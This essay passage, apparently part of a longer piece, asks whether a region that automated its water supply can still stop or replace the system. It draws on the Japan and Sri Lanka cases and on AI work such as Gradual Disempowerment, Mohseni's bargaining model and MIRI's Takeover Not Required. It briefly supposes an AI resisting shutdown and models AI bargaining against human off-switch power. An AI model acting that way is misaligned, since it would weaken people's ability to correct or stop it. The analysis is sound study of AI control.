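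But voluntariness is a poor measure of control. Colburn argues that only serious harm to the person choosing, or to people whose well-being that person treats as their own, can make a choice non-voluntary. Otherwise, someone who jumps into a pond to save a baby because it would be wrong to let it drown would be acting non-voluntarily, which he finds implausible. Suppose one official has a private well and leaves the pumps on purely out of duty to strangers, while another leaves them on only to avoid dying of thirst. On Colburn's account, the first acts voluntarily and the second doesn't, though both can do the same things to the water supply.

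Other writers reject the idea that bad alternatives make a choice non-voluntary. A contributor to Liberty Matters (2015) argues that even someone who gives in to a threat of violence acts voluntarily, because they prefer giving in to being hurt. The contributor accepts that being "better off" then means only getting what one chose. This makes the reply hard to refute but also weak, because if any choice between alternatives is voluntary, we learn nothing about how good the officials' alternatives are by calling their choice voluntary.

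The reply is right that a choice under pressure still belongs to the person who makes it. Colburn discusses Aristotle's example of sailors who throw their cargo overboard to save their ship in a storm. They are not to blame, but the decision is theirs, and they could have kept the cargo and risked sinking. Similarly, the officials decide every day to leave the pumps on, and they might decide differently if the water became poisonous enough. But they have little influence over how bad the alternatives are. That depends mostly on decisions other people made years ago, when the last operators were still working.

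### Whose switch, whose water?

So far, the costs and benefits have belonged to "the region", as if it were one person. Sourbut (2023) questions this way of talking in *Can't we just unplug it?*, which he wrote after officials at Britain's Foreign Office asked him whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. He lists six properties that make systems hard to unplug, including dependence.

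Sourbut's examples of systems that people depend on include large banks and energy production. Removing such a system damages other things that people value, which makes removal less attractive. He thinks it may matter more that particular people value each of those things and so have a reason to resist. He therefore asks who the "we" is that intends to unplug the system.

Suppose the region can supply only 10 per cent by hand, so a stop costs 2,700. A fault is poisoning a tank that serves only the hilly district, where a tenth of the residents live, and the expected harm is 3,000. By the stopping rule, the region should switch the system off. But the gains and losses fall on different people:

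| | Harm avoided by stopping | Cost of the outage | Net effect of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilly district | 3,000 | 270 | +2,730 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 2,430 | −2,430 |
| Whole region | 3,000 | 2,700 | +300 |

If people voted in their own interests, nine-tenths would vote to leave the system on. The hilly district could in theory pay the others to agree to switch it off, but it seems outrageous that the district would have to pay at least 2,430 to stop being poisoned. The contractor would side with the majority, because it earns nothing while its software is off.

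The officials' own costs differ again. They may have bottled water at home and an election next month. Emerson's equation also has an unpleasant consequence here. Residents depend on the water far more than the contractor depends on its fee, so the switch gives the officials more power over the residents than over the contractor. A total stop may be too costly for the region to use against a machine, but an official might still use the threat of one to silence a protest. (Most residents would call that an abuse of the switch, but it is a real form of power.)

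Individual residents can sometimes stop relying on the water system by drilling a well or moving away. A few hundred households could move to the neighbouring region, but that region could hardly take everybody. So even if one family can leave easily, that is no evidence that the whole region could do without its water system. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a related point about capitalism: each worker may be free to leave the working class even though the class as a whole is not.

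### When stopping becomes unthinkable

Safety engineers have started to treat unwillingness to stop a system as a failure in its own right. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply an established method of hazard analysis to systems that contain AI. In one scenario, the people in charge recognise that they should take a system offline but won't, because they depend on it. The organisation may need the revenue, other services may need the system to keep running, or powerful investors may object. The people in charge may also have staked their reputations on the project, which makes it harder to admit that anything is wrong.

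Barrett and colleagues classify this scenario under how the human controller chooses actions, separately from faults in the actuator, the part that carries out the command. In the region, the actuator is the switch, and an inspector could test it every month without learning whether anyone would press it. The paper provides prompts for people looking for hazards and has no data on how often this kind of failure happens. But the classification seems right, because repairing the switch would not make officials less afraid to use it.

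Such a fear can become the moral duty that Winner describes, to keep every major system running. In *Autonomous Technology*, he writes that planners regard apraxia, his word for a network-wide breakdown, with "worshipful awe". He compares it to Hobbes's state of nature, the ultimate horror that people must avoid above all else. Hobbes used that horror to argue that people should put up with almost any ruler. The fear of breakdown can likewise persuade people to put up with almost any water system, including one that treats the hilly district badly.

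Unlike the stopping rule, "at all costs" treats the cost of stopping as infinite, so no harm could justify stopping. A region that can supply 60 per cent by hand would then let the software do 5,000 worth of damage to avoid an outage that would cost 1,200.

The region might never discover this mistake if nobody dares propose a trial stop. A region with a good crew may then go on believing the crew is useless, and pay the contractor accordingly.

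The fear may be reasonable. Winner quotes the economist Thorstein Veblen, who thought that as industrial processes became more specialised and standardised, the system could tolerate less and less disturbance. Veblen warned that even the ordinary amount of sabotage in business might eventually cause a "fatal collapse". If he was right, officials who put off a trial stop because it looks too dangerous this year will probably find it more dangerous next year.

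## Can people be in control if they can only replace one automated system with another?

If a trial stop will only get more dangerous, the officials might do better to give up on manual operation and buy a second automated system. They could then drop the contractor and its software without needing anyone to turn valves by hand. They would still be unable to restore manual operation, but perhaps they don't need to.

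### Electricity and telephones

Most countries could not go back to life without electricity. Their hospitals, food shops and water pumps need it, and few households still have the stoves and wells their great-grandparents used. Yet these countries choose which power stations to build and close, regulate prices, and change the rules when voters complain. A country that does all this seems to control its electricity far better than one where a foreign army runs the power stations. Neither country could do without electricity, so the difference must be that only the first can decide how its supply is run and replace parts of it.

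This is a good reply to Butler's test. It is less useful as an answer to someone worried about the region, because it doesn't distinguish doing without a service from having people run it. A country can depend completely on electricity and still employ people who know how to start a power station and connect it to the grid, but the region has no such people.

Telephones are a better example. Operators used to connect calls by plugging in cords. No country could now recruit enough operators to handle its calls, and few people still know the job. But telephone companies have replaced their automatic exchanges more than once, and regulators have changed prices and made rival companies carry one another's calls. People lost control of telephones at a low level but kept it at a higher one, as Chin and colleagues' shepherd does.

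A ready replacement can even be more useful than a crew. By the stopping rule, a region whose crew can supply 60 per cent of normal output loses 1,200 during the 30 days it takes to install new software. A region with no crew, but with a replacement it can start within two days, loses only 200. A rival contractor also has a reason to keep its replacement up to date, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect, because it wants the region's fee, whereas nobody makes much money from a reserve crew.

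### Two countries that stopped something

Two national cases make it easier to see how much a replacement matters, although neither involved switching off automation. Japan stopped using nuclear power and Sri Lanka stopped importing synthetic fertiliser, but people continued to run the power stations and farms in both countries.

Japan's nuclear shutdown began in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The country's other reactors went offline over the next fourteen months, many for routine inspections after which the authorities did not let them restart. By May 2012 none was running. Power companies burned more imported gas, oil and coal, and households and firms used less electricity. This was expensive and polluting, but the country still had electricity, and some reactors have since restarted. The replacement plants already existed, had staff who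 knew how to run them, and were connected to the same grid.

Sri Lanka's government decided in April 2021 to ban synthetic fertilisers and pesticides. According to *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* (2025), no other nation had attempted a full-scale change to organic farming, and earlier Sri Lankan policies had planned a gradual one. Organic fertiliser was supposed to replace synthetic, but the country had very little of it and imported more than 95 per cent of its fertiliser. Using customs and satellite data, the economists Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes found that fertiliser imports fell by over 99 per cent within four months and that the organic share never rose above 4 per cent.

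More time might not have helped. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* compares what the four main crops needed with all the organic fertiliser that Sri Lanka had or could have made. There was not enough nitrogen for rice and the plantation crops in any of its scenarios.

After months of protests by farmers, the government lifted the ban in late November 2021, about half a year after imposing it. By then the country was too short of foreign currency to import enough fertiliser. Two United Nations food agencies, FAO and WFP (2022), estimated in their *Crop and Food Security Assessment Mission* that the 2022 harvest of paddy, or unmilled rice, was 3 million tonnes, 42 per cent less than the year before. They attributed the drop mostly to low yields after farmers had used less fertiliser and pesticide. Most of the damage to the rice harvest therefore came after the government had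 reversed its decision.

Sri Lanka could in principle have replaced the missing rice with imports, and it partly did. FAO and WFP estimated that the country needed to import 2.2 million tonnes of cereal in 2022, of which 932,000 had arrived by mid-year. They saw a serious risk that the rest would not arrive, because food imports needed the same scarce foreign currency as fertiliser and fuel. Replacements that seem independent can fail together if people have to pay for them all from the same limited funds.

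The ban was not the only cause of what followed. FAO and WFP estimated that 6.2 million people were moderately short of food, but they also describe a tax cut, the collapse of tourism in the pandemic and a default on the national debt. Jeevika Weerahewa, an agricultural economist, told Land & Climate Review, in *Why was organic policy blamed for Sri Lanka's financial crisis?*, that the economic crisis would have happened without the ban. Estimates of the ban's own cost vary. *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare* (2023), by Ghose and colleagues, gives an average loss of 1.5 per cent of income, while a later version, *Trade Policy and Access to Intermediate Inputs*, gives an average welfare loss of 7.3 per cent. Such a large change suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the model.

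The comparison with Japan is also uneven, because Japan was much richer and could pay for fuel. But its money would have been far less useful without plants to burn the fuel in. Those plants let Japan keep its reactors off while people argued about whether the reactors were safe. Sri Lanka's government did not have that much time, and gave up its policy before the main harvest.

### The locked bicycle

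People usually automate a task to control it better, and then worry that they have lost control to the machine. Di Nucci's *The Control Paradox* (2020) addresses this puzzle, but he had already given a short answer in *Are drones out of control?*, a guest post on GAEI's website. There he argues that delegating a task, whether to a person or a system, normally increases the delegator's control. His example is his bicycle, which is locked in the courtyard while he writes. The lock secures it better than he could by watching it, and he can get on with his work.

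Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014), in *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, distinguish control, which is a capacity, from the activity of controlling. A guard who watches the front door of a bank all night while robbers break in from below is controlling without having control. Conversely, people can have control over the automatic lights in their office corridor without doing anything.

They then consider whether those people need a switch that returns the lights to manual control. They suggest not, as long as those people take part in a decision process that could reverse the choice, such as a department meeting. If the university's administrators imposed the lights and won't listen, the department has no control over the lights, even if everybody likes them. This argument is very close to the case for replacement, since a guest who knows of a better lighting system can ask the department to adopt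 it.

But the corridor lights are an easy example, because a dark corridor does little harm, anyone can see whether the lights work, and an electrician could fit a different system in an afternoon. Di Nucci can also test his lock by tugging at it, and buy the next one from another maker. The region's council could vote tomorrow to end automatic pumping, but the vote would not provide operators or a second system. Sri Lanka's government had a decision process that could reverse the ban and used it, but farmers still lacked fertiliser.

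Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio say that a political leader who approved autonomous military drones may be responsible for them, but does not control them if there is no shut-down button. They prefer direct control to delegation where a system's automatic behaviour may conflict with people's wider goals, or where outsiders may take over the system and use it against them. The region faces both dangers, because its software still holds down the pressure in the hilly district and the contractor can change that software for its own purposes.

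Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (2026), suggests judging delegation to an AI agent the way managers judge outsourcing, which he considers neither wise nor reckless in itself. The comparison also applies to the pumps. A firm that outsources its bookkeeping can change bookkeepers whenever it likes, as long as someone at the firm can still read the accounts.

### Ulysses and the valves

A different defence of the region starts from the fact that people sometimes give up options on purpose. In Homer's story, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them and drowning. *Ulysses Revisited* (Elster, 2000) classifies people's reasons for doing such things and the methods they use. They may want to protect themselves against passion, a change in what they want, or time-inconsistency, where someone makes a plan and later prefers to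 break it. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or avoid learning that it exists.

A council could have similar reasons to scrap hand-turned valves. A frightened operator might close the wrong one, or a future council might send somebody out at night to give its supporters' streets more water. If the council removed the valves to prevent such mistakes or favoritism, it would have chosen to give up manual operation, and it would be odd to call that a loss of control.

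Unlike Ulysses, the region gave up its operators and valves to save money, and no one thought that removing the valves would prevent a danger. Elster explains why people may want fewer options, but that doesn't show that everyone with few options wanted few. Ulysses also knew what the rope was for and how long he would need it, and his crew could untie him once they had passed the island.

Even a council that did fear panic and favouritism could have used one of Elster's milder methods. It could have locked the valve wheels in a room that needs two keys, or required a day's delay before anyone touched them. The tanks held four days of water, so the region could wait a day. Either method would discourage misuse while keeping the valves in place.

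A commitment can also bind people who did not make it. In the preface to the same book, Elster says that he changed his mind about constitutions after a criticism from the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had written, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He points out that Ulysses tied himself up but also put wax in the rowers' ears. The council that scrapped the valves mostly bound later councils and residents who had no say. Sri Lanka's ban also bound farmers, who spent months protesting against it.

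Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, disputes the assumption that a real commitment must be self-imposed. If she is right, an earlier council's decision might commit today's residents. But people can be bound by a commitment without having any control over what it commits them to. Residents would still need to know whether they could get safe water if the software failed.

*Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) describes the traditional idea of self-binding as a calm decision that people make to prevent emotional ones later. An emergency also gives reason to doubt the assumption that the calm decision is wiser. The region's accountants were calm when they cut the training budget, but they knew nothing about the fault that would poison the water ten years later, so the officials who learn of it will know more than they did, even though they will be frightened.

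### When is a replacement good enough?

The telephone example still stands, but these points suggest that telephone companies had advantages the region would have to acquire. They could buy exchanges from makers whose products differed, they employed engineers who could tell good exchanges from bad ones, and they could keep calls going during the changeover.

First, the alternatives must be independent of the present system and of each other. The backup for the British air traffic computer failed on the same flight plan as the main system. A second system from the same supplier, or from a different supplier that bought the same components, may fail in the same way.

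Suppose the region has two systems, and each has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault of its own. Both also contain the same module for controlling valves, which has a 5 per cent chance of a serious fault. If these faults occur independently, then

chance that the present system is faulty = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5 per cent

chance that both are faulty = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 5.95 per cent

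If the present system turns out to be faulty, the chance that the replacement is also faulty is 5.95 divided by 14.5, or 41 per cent. If the two systems shared nothing and each had a 14.5 per cent chance of a fault, that chance would be only 14.5 per cent. Buying more systems helps only a little if they all contain the module, because once the present system has failed, there is a 34 per cent chance that the module is faulty, and then every system is faulty.

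Systems can also share a fault through their data. A rival would have to copy the contractor's map of the pipes, including any mistakes. If the rival also tuned its software on ten years of the present system's records, it would learn that low pressure in the hilly district is normal, and residents might get the same service as before. The problem is worst if only the present system can build its successor, because the region would then have to trust the system it wants to replace.

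Somebody also has to be able to compare the candidates. Much of this is easier than doing the work, just as people who can't cook can tell when a restaurant is bad. A laboratory can test the water, and a pressure gauge on the hill would settle the argument about the hilly district. But some faults are too rare to show up in a trial. If a system does something dangerous about once in twenty years, a one-month trial has roughly a 1 in 240 chance of revealing it. To find such a fault in advance, an engineer would have to examine the design and imagine what could go wrong. If Bainbridge is right that the understanding needed for this comes from working with a process, a region that has lost its operators may also be losing the people who could choose a replacement system.

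It matters who these people work for. Chin and colleagues observe that control is relative, so one group can have it in a situation where another has lost it. If only the contractor's engineers can compare the candidates, the contractor may be able to replace the system while the region can't. The experts also have to speak up in time. Weerahewa and colleagues (2021) warned in *Reforming Fertilizer Import Policies for Sustainable Intensification of Agricultural Systems* that Sri Lanka's ban would very likely reduce yields, cut export income and raise the cost of food imports, but their note is dated 27 August, when the ban was already more than three months old.

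Finally, people need the service to continue while the system is being replaced. A system that is only expensive or unfair can keep running while engineers install the new one, but one that is poisoning people has to stop first, and the region must get by without it until the replacement works. Four days of water at the usual 150 litres per person per day is 600 litres per person. If residents could live on 15 litres a day, the same tanks would last forty days, longer than the thirty it takes to install new software. That assumes that the water in the tanks is clean, that it can flow to street taps without pumps, and that people accept the ration. Rationing would still cost less than building ten times as many tanks.

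This isn't possible with electricity, because the region has no comparable store of it. The new software must take over almost at once, or engineers must transfer the grid to it piece by piece while the old software runs the rest.

Suppose, then, that the region buys a rival's tested software for both services, keeps it ready, and employs a few engineers who understand it. It still has no crew. How well this works depends on what has gone wrong:

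| Problem | Water | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor doubles its fee | Replacement is enough: the old software can run until the new one is ready | The same |
| The software treats one district unfairly | Enough, if the engineers check that the new software doesn't copy the old allocation | The same |
| The software becomes dangerous and has to stop | Enough, if the changeover takes less time than the clean water lasts | Enough only if the new software can take over almost immediately |
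| A part that both systems contain is faulty | Not enough | Not enough |

In the first two rows, the region has about as much control as a country has over its telephones, and demanding hand-turned valves as well would be excessive. In the third row, the region can manage its water supply if the electricity stays on. Officials would be wise never to change the water and electricity systems in the same week, because the new pump software won't work without power.

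A crew would still help in the last row's case, because a person with a wrench and a paper map doesn't run the faulty module, whoever made it. In terms of output, a crew is a much worse replacement than the rival's software, since it might supply only a tenth of the water. But it is probably the most independent replacement the region could have, and a tenth of the water would give people enough to drink while engineers repaired the module.

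## Does the answer change when AI runs the infrastructure?

A region that keeps a rival's software in reserve still needs a few engineers to compare the two systems, install the new one and repair any module they share. Ordinary automation leaves that work to people, but AI could take it over. A system that can write and test software could also monitor the pumps, trace faults, write the next control program and assess a rival's bid. The last engineers would then have as little to do as the last operators had, and when they retired, the region could lose its ability to steer and replace the system, just as it lost its manual skill.

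At first, the officials would probably feel more in control. Their switch can only turn the system on or off, but they could tell an AI system in plain English to raise the pressure in the hilly district, and the pressure might be higher by morning. AI could even help people move back towards manual operation by turning the contractor's database into paper maps or coaching beginners at the pumps.

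The officials will have trouble checking the AI system's work for rare faults. If the system has a wrong model of how one valve behaves after a hard frost, the mistake will go into both the new program and its test, so the program will pass. An engineer who had once thawed that valve might have caught the mistake.

### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, is the best-known account of where this could lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. The paper starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it. People keep these systems serving them partly on purpose, by voting or taking their money elsewhere, and partly without trying, because the systems need their work and judgement.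 For example, a council that depends on a hundred pump operators has to keep them healthy, housed and willing to turn up, whatever it thinks of them.

If AI does the work, that second kind of influence disappears. Kulveit and colleagues think the first kind weakens too. Suppose the region's revenue used to come from taxes on its workers' wages, and now comes from taxes on the company that owns the data centre. The residents can still vote, but the council can disappoint them without putting its budget at risk, so it has less reason to listen to them than to the company.

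Kulveit and colleagues also point out that these systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and that AI may pursue the rewards more effectively. A contractor saves money by skimping on maintenance, but a human foreman sometimes refuses to go along with it. An AI system told to cut costs might find every such saving. The damage also spreads from one system to another, since a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes the next replacement easier. None of this requires AI systems to seek power or conspire. At the end of the process, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

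Much depends on whether institutions treat people well because they need them. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, made the historical case for this in an interview with Wilbin, whose introduction notes that liberal democracy emerged around the time of the Industrial Revolution, "probably not coincidentally". But many other things changed in those years. Mowshowitz agrees with the paper but points out that plenty of dictators have needed their subjects' labour and still treated them terribly. The need for labour seems to make rulers keep people alive and able to work, but it doesn't guarantee much more.

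Pensioners do little paid work, yet many states pay them and count their votes. This shows that a group can keep its influence after its labour is no longer needed, at least while it lives among workers who expect to join it. Nobody has seen what happens when the whole population does little paid work.

### How much need is enough?

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models the question as a bargain over one unit of resources. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The AI in the model acts as if it had goals of its own, unlike the region's pump software. If AI remains only a tool, people are bargaining with whoever controls it, so the contractor can take the AI's place in the model.

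The important quantity is the AI's independence, θ, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. If it makes a deal, it works at full productivity with a share 1 − x of the resources. If it takes everything and does without people, it gets only θ. An AI that cares nothing for people therefore gains from the deal only if 1 − x is greater than θ.

People have a minimum as well. Call x_h the share that would leave them exactly as well off as they were before AI, and x̄ the share that keeps human labour and institutions going. Some division leaves both sides better off only if

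θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

In Mohseni's formula for human welfare, if AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need a quarter of them to be as well off as before. If sustaining the workforce takes less than that, both sides can gain as long as the AI is less than 75 per cent independent. At 80 per cent, no division of the resources benefits both. The condition doesn't include the AI's overall power, so a highly capable system could still have to treat people decently if it needed them to repair its cooling pipes.

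Mohseni represents the off switch as γ, the damage people could do if bargaining failed, measured as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. If the AI is fully independent, a deal can leave people better off than they were before AI only if γ is greater than x_h, which here means that people must be able to destroy more than a quarter of the AI's output. Being able to disable data centres that produce 30 of 100 units would be enough. If total output grows to 1,000 units and people can still destroy only 30, γ falls to 3 per cent.

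A switch that stopped everything would still threaten 100 per cent of the total, however large the total became. So the pessimistic conclusion depends on people losing the ability to stop more than a small part of the whole, which Mohseni assumes rather than derives. Mohseni also assumes that AI will need people less and less, but acknowledges that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI's dependence on people need not end.

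Even when a good deal exists, people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks broke down. In that case, a region without human operators would be far worse off than before it automated, when people could at least work the valves. If skills recover as slowly as in the enrichment-paradox model, the region's bargaining position would stay weak for years.

### A cost that keeps rising

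*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security by the AI researcher Hendrycks and the technology executives Schmidt and Wang, argues that competition will drive people into this position. In its account, managers who refuse advice from AI fall behind those who take it. AI handles emails and paperwork at first, then whole departments and supply chains. Once work moves at the speed of AI, only more AI can keep up with it. The paper calls this self-reinforcing dependence.

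The next stage is "irreversible entanglement", in which removing AI from essential infrastructure and markets would risk collapse, and people have lost the skills to take charge again. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this to power grids, which nobody can shut off without enormous losses, and they expect the losses from switching off AI to keep growing. People reach this stage through decisions that each look sensible and save a little time or money, without anyone seizing power.

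They offer no measurements for this, and the comparison with power grids is less gloomy than they make it sound, because countries that can't live without electricity still regulate it and replace its parts. The competitive pressure also varies a lot. An army that refuses AI may lose a war, but a water board usually has no rival waiting to take its customers. It could keep a few human engineers for decades if voters would pay for them. (The contractor does have rivals, and may cut its own engineers to win the contract.)

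Hendrycks and colleagues' main proposal is for states to deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, which could include physical attacks on data centres. If the same data centres ran a region's water supply, a foreign government could shut off the water by attacking them. The researchers also suggest building AI infrastructure far from population centres, which would protect residents from an explosion but not from losing their water.

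MIRI, an institute that campaigns for a halt to AI development, published *Takeover Not Required* in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. In one of the paper's examples, two investment firms use equally good AI systems to trade shares. The first firm has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it. The second follows its system blindly, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns much more. The paper argues that people will eagerly hand over control, so AI will not need to take it.

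The MIRI essay is strongest on why people would not take back control. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electric power across the country for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. The essay also cites the 2003 blackout, which lasted 29 hours and may have killed as many as 90 people. Anyone who proposed causing a similar blackout on purpose would have to persuade a public that didn't agree there was a threat.

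It then describes a hypothetical hospital that saves a hundred lives a week, brings in AI and saves two hundred. Anyone who suggests removing the AI now seems to be killing a hundred patients a week, although saving a hundred was acceptable a year ago. This is a persuasive account of the politics, but it doesn't separate two kinds of loss. If the doctors have kept their skills, removing the AI takes the hospital back to a hundred, so it loses only the hundred that the AI added. If they have lost so much skill that they would save only forty, the loss is 160 a week. The extra sixty comes from dependence on the AI, and the hospital could have avoided it without giving up the AI.

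The essay concludes that "we can just shut it down" is not a real option, at least for a fast, worldwide response to an AI system that has gone wrong. That may well be right, but the conclusion is much less convincing for slower or more local action, since Japan did without its reactors for a time. The essay also says that AI makes it cheaper for firms to replace old software, which should help a region that wants to change contractors, if it has more than one good system to choose from.

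A capable AI system might also try to prevent people from stopping it, but none of these arguments needs that to happen.

### Reversible in practice

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that switching off a model on known hardware is often a practical and effective safeguard. But they worry that it stops only one component when the danger may lie in a wider process. If an AI system has already sent a bad dosing schedule to forty treatment plants, the plants will keep following it after officials switch the AI off.

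Sienicki and Sienicki list several factors that affect whether people can intervene. People must notice the harmful activity and trace it to its source, someone must have the authority to act, and they must then isolate the right parts. The outcome also depends on how much other services need the system and whether an independent fallback exists. Sienicki and Sienicki don't combine these factors into a score. Spare copies show why that would be hard, because they can keep the water running while engineers repair the main system, but if the fault is in the software itself, the engineers must find and stop every copy too.

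They observe that an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access to the machines, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it depends on them and has no workable alternative. For them, the question is "whether delegation remains reversible in practice", whatever right people have on paper to withdraw it. Fallback systems, human expertise and tested changeover procedures can all make delegation easier to reverse.

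This improves on "irreversible entanglement" because it doesn't decide any case in advance. A region that has delegated nearly everything might still pass if a crew takes over one district every spring, while a neighbour that has delegated much less might fail because the one engineer who understood the pumps has moved abroad. The paper is a conceptual analysis, so it can't show how many real organisations are in either position.

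### Owners

Some critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* think people would keep control because they would own the AI. The fullest version of this argument is in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a writer who admires parts of the paper. The writer argues that people would lose their wages, but if AI systems earned none either, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, cheap copying might push those wages down to the cost of running the computers. Governments could also tax whatever the AI systems still earned and give the money to people. If AI systems earned 600 of every 1,000 and people earned 400, a 50 per cent tax on the AI systems would raise people's income to 700.

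The writer concedes that only a small fraction of people would own much of this capital and expects power to concentrate in their hands, but doubts that everyone would lose it. The heads of leading governments and AI companies are a small group, and if AI reliably did what they wanted, they could ask it whether they were about to lose control and then agree to avoid it. In the notes, the writer guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite such reliable AI are about a tenth as likely as the alternatives, extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from unreliable AI.

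*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) answers the ownership argument with the example of the landed aristocracy, a small class that owned nearly all the capital and ran politics before the Industrial Revolution but lost its influence afterwards. Duvenaud makes a similar point about kings, who began by owning everything and ended up as figureheads. Both examples show that owners can lose influence without anyone confiscating their property. But the aristocrats lost out to other people, who had factories and wanted votes, and a comfortable life as a figurehead is much better than the fate Kulveit and colleagues fear.

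Mowshowitz objects more directly that owners who insist on approving what their AI does will lose to owners who give it a goal and leave it alone, so in time most owners will leave it alone. They would still own it, much as a small shareholder can own part of a company without knowing what it does.

Residents with shares in the region's contractor would be richer and might outvote its managers at the annual meeting. They could hire operators if any existed. But if nobody had learned to run a pumping station, a large dividend would not get them water on the day the software failed.

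### Law and elections

Other replies rely on law and politics. Mohseni reports that the economist Robin Hanson gives most weight to a law that all parties accept, under which people could live on income from what they own, as retired people do. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to remain subservient however intelligent it becomes, because people set its goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, responds to the fear of gradual disempowerment by noting that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *All Watched Over* (2026) credits checks and balances for the success of the United States over 250 years, and argues that no single party, including the AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence.

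Elections are valuable now because voters can pay for a reserve crew while there is still somebody to train it. Kulveit and colleagues don't deny this, but they claim that voting gets weaker when nobody needs the voters, even if people keep the right to vote. A council elected by a landslide could order the contractor to make its software safer, but the council would need to employ somebody who could read the software, or trust another AI system to read it, to find out whether the contractor had obeyed.

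### Rivals

The economist Tyler Cowen's reply, *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), centers on that other AI system. Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He expects AI to be cheap and widely owned, and sees no reason why American and Chinese AI systems should collude against people. He adds that an individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. He thinks "checks and balances forever" is a much more likely outcome.

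Mowshowitz replies that the paper never relied on collusion. Its AI systems compete with one another, and that competition pushes people out of decisions. He compares people to monkeys, who get no protection from the checks and balances that humans impose on one another. He is right about what the paper says. Three contractors can compete for the region's business without any of them employing a human operator, and the competition gives them a reason not to employ one.

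But Cowen's point is stronger than Mowshowitz allows. A council that distrusted one company's AI could pay a rival to inspect its work, and the rival would have an incentive to find faults. This would make up for some of the lost engineers, provided the rival's system was independent and had not learned the same mistakes from the same records. Cowen's comparison with an individual is weaker. One person has never had much power alone, but a hundred operators who stopped work together did, and the automated region has no such group.

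### Would people let it happen?

All these scenarios can happen only if people go along with them for years. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. He finds it implausible that society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, since people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He thinks people's expectations of the most advanced AI may even cause the biggest disruptions before it arrives.

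After one poisoning, residents of the region might march on the council and demand human operators, and no council would want to fight the next election against them. But Jedlička doesn't show that such a backlash would be large enough or directed at the right target, and he himself names lock-in among the social mechanisms that matter. If the backlash came after the last instructor had died, residents could still force the contractor's office to close, but nobody would be left to train a human crew.

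*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests another of the critics' arguments, that because the process is gradual, people can wait until they understand it better and then respond with AI's help. That would be sensible if the early signs were alarming, but in the region they were a few retirements and a lower wage bill.

The same notes contain a deeper objection, which is that handing decisions to AI need not be a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, and AI that truly served them might give them more effective control over their lives. Chin and colleagues likewise don't require people to control AI systems, as long as people keep control of what they care about. If the water is cleaner and the allocation fairer, residents ordinarily shouldn't mind who made the decisions. They should mind if they have no way to find out that the system has stopped serving them, or nothing to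 replace it with when they do find out.

### How long is permanent?

People might reasonably risk a dependence that they can undo in a few years. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that calling a loss irreversible requires evidence about what removes the realistic alternatives, because people who haven't recovered by a certain date may still recover later.

For the region, one such mechanism is growth in the work itself. Recall that its supply now uses 50,000 control tasks an hour, that a worker can do 10, and that it can train 200 workers a year. Suppose it starts with no crew, nobody leaves, and AI keeps adding tasks at 10 per cent a year:

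| Years of training | Tasks the crew can do per hour | Tasks the supply uses per hour | Share done by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 80,500 | 12% |
| 10 | 20,000 | 129,700 | 15% |
| 20 | 40,000 | 336,400 | 12% |
| 30 | 60,000 | 872,500 | 7% |

The region keeps training people, and nobody tries to stop it, but the crew is never able to do more than about 15 per cent of the work. This matters much less if the network can still run on the original 1,000 tasks, which the crew could handle within a year.

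Somebody could also deliberately stop the region from retraining operators. Retraining is possible only while the automated supply keeps running, so whoever controls the supply could threaten to shut it off as soon as the first class enrolled. Mowshowitz therefore separates the point when people can no longer recover from the point when they come to harm. He quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who put the first at one to five years away and human extinction at 10 to 20 years away. These estimates come without a calculation and are of little use for judging any particular water supply. The order of events is still plausible, because the region could no longer recover quickly once its last operator left, and everyone still had water that day.

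### What would a pause prove?

AI developers can pause their own work, which is some evidence that people can still stop AI. The strength of that evidence depends on what they stop. If a developer stops training its next model, it loses time and perhaps revenue, but its customers can keep using the current one. If it withdraws a model already in use, customers bear more of the loss, but they can usually go back to an older model or try a competitor's while the developer's human engineers look for the fault.

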